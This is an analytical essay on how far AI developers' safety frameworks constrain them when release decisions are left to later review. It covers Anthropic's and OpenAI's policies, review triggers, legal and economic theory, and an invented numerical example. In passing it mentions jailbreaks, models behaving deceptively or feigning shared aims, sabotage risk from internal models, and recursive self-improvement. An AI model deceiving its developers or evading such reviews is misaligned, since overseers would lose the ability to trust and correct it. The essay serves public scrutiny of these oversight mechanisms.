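# How far AI safety frameworks bind developers when they leave release decisions to later review

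## What does it mean to leave a release decision to later review?

A safety framework is an AI developer's public policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar policies by early 2026.

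Under most frameworks, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add those safeguards before going further. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, TIME's *Exclusive: New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that in internal tests the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic released it under stricter measures than any previous model: tighter cybersecurity, defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its restrictions) and extra systems to detect and refuse harmful requests.

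This mechanism is less automatic than it sounds, because much of it depends on judgements that nobody has yet made when the company publishes its framework. Under many frameworks, someone will review the evidence later and decide then whether to release a given model. Such a clause creates a deferred decision, and how much it constrains the developer depends on details that are easy to miss.

### Why developers began to publish frameworks

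In 2023 no American law set out what developers had to do about a model with dangerous abilities, and the science of measuring those abilities was young. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains frameworks as a response to the immature science. He argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough "if-then commitments" early (if a model can do this, then we will do that) and revise them as they learn. He compares them to a minimum viable product, a crude first version that a firm releases to find its faults. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since he later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, but his account does explain why the early frameworks had so little detail and why their drafters expected to change them.

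Anthropic also argued that a company has a financial reason to build safeguards in time if it cannot release a model until they are ready. It hoped for what it calls a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have the best protections. Governments added pressure, as when the British government asked leading developers in autumn 2023 to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park.

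At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the practice a shared commitment by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to say what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. Each company was to publish a framework covering these points before the following summit, in France in February 2025.

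The strongest undertaking is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below its thresholds. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. The prohibition therefore applies only if the company later judges its own mitigations inadequate.

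### Three kinds of promise

Frameworks make different kinds of promises, often in the same paragraph. A reader who treats them all alike will overestimate some and underestimate others.

A flat promise commits the developer to do something, or to refrain from it, whatever happens. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards on them. Anyone can check the publication dates to see whether the company has kept to this schedule.

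A conditional promise states what the developer will do if some condition holds. In the 2023 version of the same policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Readers have since disputed how firm that commitment was. Conditional promises are harder to check because the condition usually depends on tests that the company runs itself. Once the facts are known, though, the text leaves little room for argument about what the developer should do.

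A developer that promises to decide later has not committed to an outcome and, in many cases, has not committed to a test either. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic defined two levels of safeguards, ASL-2 for its models at the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not defined ASL-4 in the form it had promised, with both thresholds and "warning sign" tests. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

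Whereas that example deferred the drafting of a standard, Version 3.0 defers the release decision itself. Anthropic will explain in its Risk Reports why it chose to keep developing and deploying its models, but no particular finding in a report obliges it to stop. Williams and Freund point out that a report could therefore conclude that risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment.

A conditional promise can be hard to distinguish from a deferred decision. "We will not release the model if it scores above 50% on this test" is a conditional promise. "We will not release the model if risks remain unacceptable" has the same grammar, but someone must still decide what counts as unacceptable, and will do so when the model is finished and customers are waiting. The Seoul undertaking is hard to place in either category, as is much of the language in the frameworks that followed it.

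### The five parts of a deferred decision

A deferred decision can still be demanding, depending on five things, each of which a framework may state precisely, vaguely or not at all.

- The trigger is the event, test result or date that obliges the developer to hold the review. Without one, the company can put the review off indefinitely and break no promise.
- The standard is what the review must find before the model may go ahead. It can be a number, an argument that has to persuade somebody, or no more than the company's own satisfaction.
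- The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to decide after the review: a chief executive, a safety officer, the board, conceivably an outsider.
- The default is what happens to the model if nobody has held the review, or if the result is unclear.
- The power to amend is the developer's ability to rewrite any of the other four before the review takes place.

The default gets the least attention, but it often matters most because tests for dangerous capabilities are so often inconclusive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company did not know whether Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon but could not rule it out. Anthropic therefore applied the stricter safeguards, and would relax them if further testing showed that the model did not need them. If its default had been to use ordinary safeguards until somebody proved the danger, it would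 have released the same model with weaker protection after the same inconclusive tests.

A company that can amend its framework at any time can change the trigger, the standard and the default. The LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* therefore concludes that the policy ultimately rests on trust. That goes a little too far if it suggests the text has no effect, because a company that has to amend a published rule to escape it must at least do so where others may notice, and may have to give a reason.

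### Where binding force comes from

A commitment's binding force is how much it changes what a developer does when the developer has reasons to break it. A promise to run tests that the company would have run anyway has very little binding force, however strongly it is worded. Binding force can come from law, internal governance or reputation.

Few legal duties applied at first. In May 2025, TIME described the frameworks as voluntary policies that companies could discard at will, judging their own compliance and facing no outside penalty for a breach. The European Union's AI Act and newer statutes in California and New York have since added legal duties. However, the document that matters to a regulator may not be a company's best-known one. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its RSP alongside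 it.

Internal governance means the people and procedures inside a company that make a breach awkward. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations, and an annual outside review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Such arrangements work best against quiet evasion and do much less to restrain leaders who change course openly and by the proper procedure.

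Reputation works through customers, recruits, journalists and politicians. Williams and Freund think the old pause pledge had some force of this sort, because deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. However, reputational pressure depends on visible breaches, which limits its effect on deferred decisions. A company that has promised only to review and decide can hold the review and then go ahead without breaking its promise.

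### A worked example: the delay of November 2026

Amodei announced a decision of this kind in his essay of 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

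The announcement concerns training, which comes before release, and Amodei made it in an essay rather than in the company's framework. But it has all the parts of a deferred release decision and is short enough to examine one part at a time.

Anthropic named a month, but no day, as the trigger. Press accounts of the essay mention no test, report or meeting that has to take place that month.

The standard is weaker than it first looks. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company then had, but gave no public measure of how much higher. Whether the delay is extended depends on satisfaction with "progress", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and a company can be satisfied with its progress before it reaches its goal. There is evidence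 of real work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. These steps show effort, but nobody outside the company knows how many security issues remain or what number would be acceptable.

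Amodei's announcement identifies the decision-maker only as "we" and does not assign the January judgement to any officer, board or outside evaluator. Anthropic's own framework is more specific elsewhere. It requires the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report when a decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to risks that other developers already create.

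"We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" and "we will not start until we are satisfied" sound alike but set different defaults. Under the first wording, the delay ends unless somebody acts to extend it, while under the second it continues until somebody acts to end it. The difference matters when the review slips or its members disagree, but not when the company holds an honest review and reaches a clear answer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog hostile to the company, takes the announcement in the second sense and says that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. The reported condition, that pretraining begins in January unless the company decides otherwise, fits the first sense better.

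Anthropic stated no limit on its power to amend. The delay is unilateral, and Amodei describes the measures in the essay as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

The announcement gives a month and an undefined standard, identifies the decision-maker only as the company, and leaves the default to be inferred. It combines a delay with a promise, and the evidence for the delay is fairly good. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs and called it a pause. Another replied that such a public fake would invite a whistleblower. Better evidence comes from Tech Trenches, the company's harshest critic. The blog complains that no outsider saw the original November date, but it also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Because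 false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the blog accepts that the company did delay something. Anthropic's word is still the only evidence for the length of the delay and the reasons for it.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to the Associated Press report that WPXI carried as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not seem alarmed, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the essay. Anthropic has not yet had to give up anything to keep its promise to extend the delay. That promise will be tested in January if the security work is behind schedule while a rival is keeping to its own schedule.

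### The paused releases and the 14-day wait

The essay reported two further restraints, and their scope is narrower than the headlines suggested.

Anthropic has paused the release of some new frontier models to the general public until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today. Scripps News, in a CNN report, describes the pause as covering new frontier models in general, but adds that the company has kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top-of-the-line Mythos and Fable lines. As Business Today words it, a model stays on hold until the company finds the safeguards good enough, so delay or disagreement keeps it from the public. This default is the opposite of the one under the January date. The standard, again, has no published measure. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment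 of one frontier model, meaning its use by the company's own staff and systems.

The 14-day waiting period is closer to an unconditional promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to produce later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which then does the same. Once the company approves the model for internal use, it may still use it immediately for safety, security and alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the measure experimental, and he has said that the period may grow.

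The restriction lapses automatically after 14 days, without a review and regardless of what anyone has learned about the model. Its value therefore lies in the extra time and what staff choose to do with it. The company also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other research, since a technique that makes a model more reliable may well make it more capable too. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei announced no outside check on the period and no published log of which jobs used the new model.

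Amodei's proposed legislation is much stricter than his company's experiment. It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and would let regulators block models that lack the required safeguards. His reason, which thezvi quotes with approval, is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

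## Why do developers keep these decisions open, and what does it cost?

The people who designed the first frameworks meant to leave much less to later judgement by using if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky recommends. Anthropic built its first policy on these commitments, then gave up the most demanding one, the pledge to pause, in February 2026. Its reasons are better than some of its critics allow, though the critics have good replies. Lawyers and economists have had versions of the same argument for decades, and their work helps show where the two sides disagree.

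### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the idea in detail. A developer promises to delay deployment or development if a model reaches a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, before the required safeguards are ready.

His worked example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The model crosses the tripwire if its coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests "substantial" might mean more than 10% for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A developer with such a model may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain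 the weights. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

This is a demanding promise, but somebody has to find out whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The most direct experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. That would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, which shows where novices need help but does not measure any real model. Evaluators in 2024 mostly used simple tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

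Answering such questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that answers them badly is therefore unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but answering them well doesn't show that a model is one. Karnofsky noted that a developer could leave a safety margin by acting as soon as tests suggested that a model was getting close to this ability. He also warned that many of the tests could look ill-conceived in another year or two.

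### The case for waiting

He turned out to be right about the biology tests. In explaining its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real biology laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time researchers finish a study of that length, developers have more powerful models. If a company had promised in 2023 never to release a model that passed the quick tests, it would now be blocking releases because of tests that can't distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable.

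A threshold set years ahead can also lead a developer to put effort in the wrong place. Karnofsky, who spent much of his time at Anthropic on the earlier policy, thinks its security requirement may have done this. It led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, when broader protection against many threats might have done more good. He is more positive about the requirement for strong resistance to jailbreaks on weapons questions. Meeting it took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have done so without the requirement.

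Anthropic could not meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought the old policy implied that the company would protect models it might build within two years from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do this in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

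Williams and Freund describe three options for a company in this position. It can keep its promise and fall behind. It can argue that its own model adds little risk and invoke an escape clause, which lets it relax its safeguards when rivals lack similar ones. Or it can drop the promise, explain why, and adopt other measures instead. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that the added risk is small even when it is not.

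The same pressure can distort testing. If work must stop once testers find that a model has crossed a threshold, everyone involved has a reason not to find it. Karnofsky argues that staff can describe risks more honestly when a bad result does not trigger a drastic penalty. This may be the best argument for deferral, because it means a strict rule can make the evidence needed to apply it less reliable. But it is also an argument for giving the assessment to someone who loses nothing from a bad result. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist to do this work on a broad scale, and Williams and Freund reply that the company could do more to help create them.

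The remaining argument is that a careful developer that stops while its rivals carry on may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Karnofsky also expects that, in the present political climate, a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look deluded and encourage its competitors. Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signalled danger and might have spurred others to act. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a promise about them.

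Anthropic's delay of November 2026 gives his side some support, since no published rule required the company to wait. But a company gives up much less by waiting six weeks than by pausing for several years, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in the case that worried him.

### The case for deciding in advance

A company gives up almost nothing by promising restraint when it writes a framework, because the dangerous model does not exist yet. By the time it reviews the model, it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something similar. The company gains from the release, while most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. Some critics of the 2026 policy complained that discussion of it had largely overlooked the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from the company's stock market listing.

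Karnofsky had made part of this argument himself in the Carnegie Endowment primer, where he wrote that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped that companies would try out safeguards, that auditors and standards bodies would refine them, and that governments would then make the workable ones compulsory. He and his critics therefore agree that voluntary promises are weak, but disagree about whether Anthropic should have kept its promise when governments did not regulate.

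The pledge had mattered a great deal to some critics. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens but could not free himself to steer towards them. The critic concluded that Anthropic would have paused only if its leaders thought it a good idea at the time, since they could change the policy if they did not.

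Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it. He also denied that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of effort, which is fair evidence that a written policy has some inertia. However, the company completed the revision before it reached the levels at which the old promise would have become very burdensome, so the inertia did not last until outsiders most needed it.

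Anthropic presents the timing as a matter of candour. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though critical of the new approach, supports the company on this point. The paper says the approach relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself, but it still considers an open breach better than a silent one, and much better than quietly changing the rules just before a release.

Another critic attacked the argument about rivals, saying that a developer's caution depends on what it does, so one that matches a reckless competitor's pace to keep its influence has become less cautious, whatever its intentions. Karnofsky generally answers that companies should seek the most risk reduction for a given commercial sacrifice. He fears that large sacrifices for modest benefits would provoke a backlash and discredit safety work. Whether he is right depends on how governments and competitors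 would respond to a large sacrifice, and no leading developer has yet made one large enough to find out.

He concedes that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing, so his policy depends on staff who take it seriously. Williams and Freund would have liked some additional commitments that are easy to make but firm, such as minimum staffing or spending on safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. A company can make such promises without knowing how to measure biological risk. Because the tests are immature, a company has good reason to postpone judging a model, but less reason to leave open who will judge it or what happens to it in the meantime.

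Another drawback of delay is that people's sense of what is alarming can change in the meantime. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers honour the commitments they would have written a few years ago. In 2020, for example, a developer might have promised to pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims, and models have since done these things or come close. The argument is vulnerable to hindsight, since anyone writing such a list today can choose conditions that models have already met. A document actually written in 2020 would show what people thought at the time, which is one reason to write thresholds down early even if they are poor.

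### Rules against standards

Legal scholars discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. This legal sense of "standard" is narrower than the one used for the five parts of a deferred decision, where a standard could also be a number. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. How detailed the law should be is a separate question.

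Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance. Open standards tend to take more work to use, because people have to predict how the standard will apply to them and the adjudicator has to interpret it for past conduct. People are more likely to follow a rule when it is easier to find out what it requires. But a rule may forbid harmless conduct or permit harmful conduct that its drafters did not foresee.

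On cost alone, it seems sensible for developers to leave release decisions about dangerous AI to later review instead of setting thresholds in advance. A sound threshold requires research that nobody had done in 2023. A developer also releases few frontier models, so a threshold would apply to few decisions after the work of drafting it, and each decision is important enough to justify an expensive review.

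Kaplow's comparison involves an adjudicator, but under most frameworks the developer writes the standard, acts on it and then judges its own conduct, like a driver who decides whether his own speed was reasonable. It therefore has little reason to prepare for a strict interpretation. It also knows more than outsiders about its test results and the cost of delay, and can choose a reading of the standard that suits it. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic, which they say will be "grading its own homework".

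### Time inconsistency

An impartial judge would remove that conflict of interest, but another problem might remain. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that policymakers who choose the best action at each moment can do worse than if they followed a rule. This can happen even when everyone shares the same goal and the policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

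Suppose a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. If it could convince them that it would never build flood defences there, nobody would move in. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then pays for dams and levees. Paying for these defences is sensible once the houses are there, but people built the houses only because they expected the government to protect them.

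Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation, in a simple model:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive constant. Once people have formed their expectations, a policymaker can reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than they expected. But people understand this temptation and expect higher inflation from the start. On average their expectations are right, so the term in brackets is zero and unemployment stays at its natural rate, while inflation is higher. A policymaker who had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the extra inflation.

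The problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's earlier actions depended on what they expected that policymaker to choose. This can happen even when each policymaker considers the whole future.

Much as on the flood plain, engineers at an AI company who expect their managers to release a model whether or not the safeguards are ready have less reason to finish the safeguards in time. If the safeguards are unfinished when the model comes up for review, releasing it with a partial fix may look like the best option. If the engineers believe that the company will hold the model back, they start work earlier, and the company may never have to delay a release. Anthropic counted on this incentive in its first policy, and the company's progress against jailbreaks suggests that it worked.

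Milton Friedman had already made an argument for rules that, unlike Kydland and Prescott's, depends on policymakers' ignorance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that he thought their information and tools were so imperfect that even well-meant attempts to steady the economy could destabilise it. He believed a rule that let the money supply grow at a fixed percentage rate would at least do no harm. Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from similar ignorance about AI when he called for rough early frameworks. Their disagreement depends on whether a harmless rule exists. Holding a model back looks harmless if one considers only that model, but much less so if a less careful rival will release its own.

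Developers can commit to a rule and still respond to new evidence. Kydland and Prescott allow for rules that make a decision depend on later observations, and an if-then commitment is one such rule. But to write one, a developer must say in advance which observations will matter, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone can yet do this for the most dangerous systems.

### An invented example with numbers

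The figures in this example are invented. Releasing a model gives society a total benefit of 1 unit, all of which goes to the developer. An accident would cause society 100 units of harm. The developer does not yet know the probability of an accident, but a later review will reveal it exactly. If the developer bears only part of the harm, release can be worth more to it than to society.

| Accident probability found | Chance of this finding | Value of release to society | Value to a developer bearing 20% of the harm | Value to a developer bearing 50% |
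|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 0.3 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −9 | −1 | −4 |

For example, if release has a benefit of 1 and a 3% chance of causing a harm of 100, the expected harm is 3, so release is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to society. A developer that receives the full benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm expects to gain 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The expected value of a policy is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

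| Policy | Expected value to society |
|---|---|
| Always release | −1.2 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Release only below a binding 1% limit | 0.3 |
| Developer bearing 20% of the harm decides freely | −0.3 |
| Developer bearing 50% of the harm decides freely | 0.3 |
| Crude fixed test that blocks every dangerous model and half the safe ones | 0.15 |

Defenders of deferral can point out that an accurate review is worth twice as much as the crude test. They can add that leaving the developer free to decide does no damage if it bears more than a third of the harm, because it would then withhold the 3% model. Liability is one way to raise that share. The crude test's value also depends on the assumption that it catches every dangerous model. If it missed one in ten, its value would fall to zero, and if it missed more than three in ten, society would do better to let the 20% developer decide.

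Their opponents can reply that the 20% developer does worse than a complete ban. This developer is honest and knows the accident probability exactly, but it releases the 3% model because it benefits from doing so. More research into testing would not change that decision, but even a test that wrongly blocks half the safe models would improve the result by 0.45.

Suppose, in the same example, that the 20% developer uses the crude test but can override it by accepting a moderate loss of reputation, worth 0.5. It would override the test to release a safe model that had been blocked, because the release is worth 0.9 to it, but not to release the 3% model, which is worth only 0.4. Society would get 0.3, the same as under the binding limit, not counting the developer's loss of reputation. If the loss were less than 0.4, the developer would also release the 3% model, and if it were more than 0.9,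 the developer would never override the test. Karnofsky says he wants some friction in revising Anthropic's policy, though less than there was for the 2026 version, and in this example the outcome depends heavily on how much friction there is.

So far the harm comes from the developer's incentives. To add time inconsistency, suppose that recruits and legislators give the 20% developer trust worth 0.2 if they believe it will keep to the 1% limit. The developer can expect 0.74 if it keeps the promise (0.54 from safe releases plus 0.2 from trust) and 0.66 if it makes no promise, so it would like to promise. But once the recruits have joined and the legislators have turned to other matters, a 3% model is still worth 0.4 to it. Outsiders who foresee this will withhold their trust, and the developer will get only 0.66, when a binding promise would have given it 0.74.

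The model leaves out several factors. Real developers can add safeguards and release later, and a release often benefits users as well as the developer. If a rival is about to release something equally dangerous, holding back prevents less harm than the table suggests. A catastrophe might also cost more than any company could pay, which limits how much of the harm a developer can bear.

The most serious simplification is assuming that the review finds the true probability and reports it honestly. Under the binding 1% limit, the 20% developer would gain 0.4 by reporting a 3% risk as below 1%, and ambiguous tests would let it do so. The limit achieves its 0.3 only if the developer reports the risk honestly or someone else measures it.

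## What triggers the review, and what standard must a model meet?

The developer in the invented example always held its review on time and had a 1% limit to apply. A real developer has to decide which events require a review, what the review must find, and what happens to the model if the test results are unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have made quite different choices, and both have revised them since 2025.

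The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026, when it announced a rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic revises its policy more often. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dates from before the company gave up its pause pledge, and version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

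### Events that start a review

A planned release triggers review under OpenAI's framework, which covers frontier models "that we plan to deploy externally". The framework also covers an existing model when the terms of access change substantially, for example when customers are allowed to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or when the company releases the weights. A customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to train it to stop refusing requests. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model, and staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

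Because the tests must come before the release, skipping them would clearly breach the framework. However, the framework covers only deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", and it excludes those whose risks an earlier report on safeguards already addresses. Someone therefore has to make a quick judgement about the model to decide whether it needs the review. The Safety Advisory Group does this in doubtful cases.

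When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of the new model. This clause does not make the release depend on a particular conclusion. The policy separately requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but does not list which decisions are relevant.

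Test results can also start a review, or a deeper stage of one. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance for each automated test, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group weighs a high score alongside all the other evidence, including how sound the test was, and can order a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, observes that the framework does not discuss the details of these tests. Readers therefore can't tell from the framework which score would start a review or a deep dive.

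Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, one year brings two ordinary years of progress, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9).

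In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a simpler test, which was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The July wording measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, which is probably a higher bar. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop a release, but it does require an outside review of any Risk Report that Anthropic has heavily redacted.

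The 2025 version also required Anthropic to hold a full assessment when a model reached "4x or more in Effective Compute" compared with the last model it had fully assessed. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Outsiders could not measure it exactly, but staff could, which left them little room to argue about whether a model had reached the threshold. The trigger that replaced it, "significantly more capable," has no number, so Anthropic exchanged what Kaplow calls a rule for what he calls a standard.

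Between February and July, it also changed which earlier models it compares a new model with. Under version 3.0, these were the models in its latest Risk Report. They now include every model whose relevant risks it has analysed in public, including in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. This saves it from publishing the same analysis twice. But on a literal reading, a series of models might never trigger the clause if each improves slightly on the last and gets a short analysis in a system card. Those models would still appear in the next Risk Report.

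InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed industry-wide capability limits. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass one. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values that OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, however precise they are. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

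Elapsed time is much easier to check. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It used elapsed time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements. The interval had been three months until October 2024, when the company lengthened it, saying the shorter one forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations.

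Anthropic must currently publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each covers the models that were public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable and published a separate analysis. OpenAI promises to reassess its tests "as needed", without setting a date.

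### Models in use inside the company

A review tied to public release can come too late, because a developer's staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI's framework therefore covers AI agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a broader practice. The company now divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

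This is the clearest trigger either company has described, because it comes before each wider use and doesn't depend on a test score. But it appears in a blog post, and OpenAI writes only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

Anthropic's rule for internal models mostly applies after a model is already in use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. This requirement sets no deadline for making the determination, so a model could be in use for a long time before the 30 days begin. To narrow this gap, Anthropic requires its next Risk Report to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

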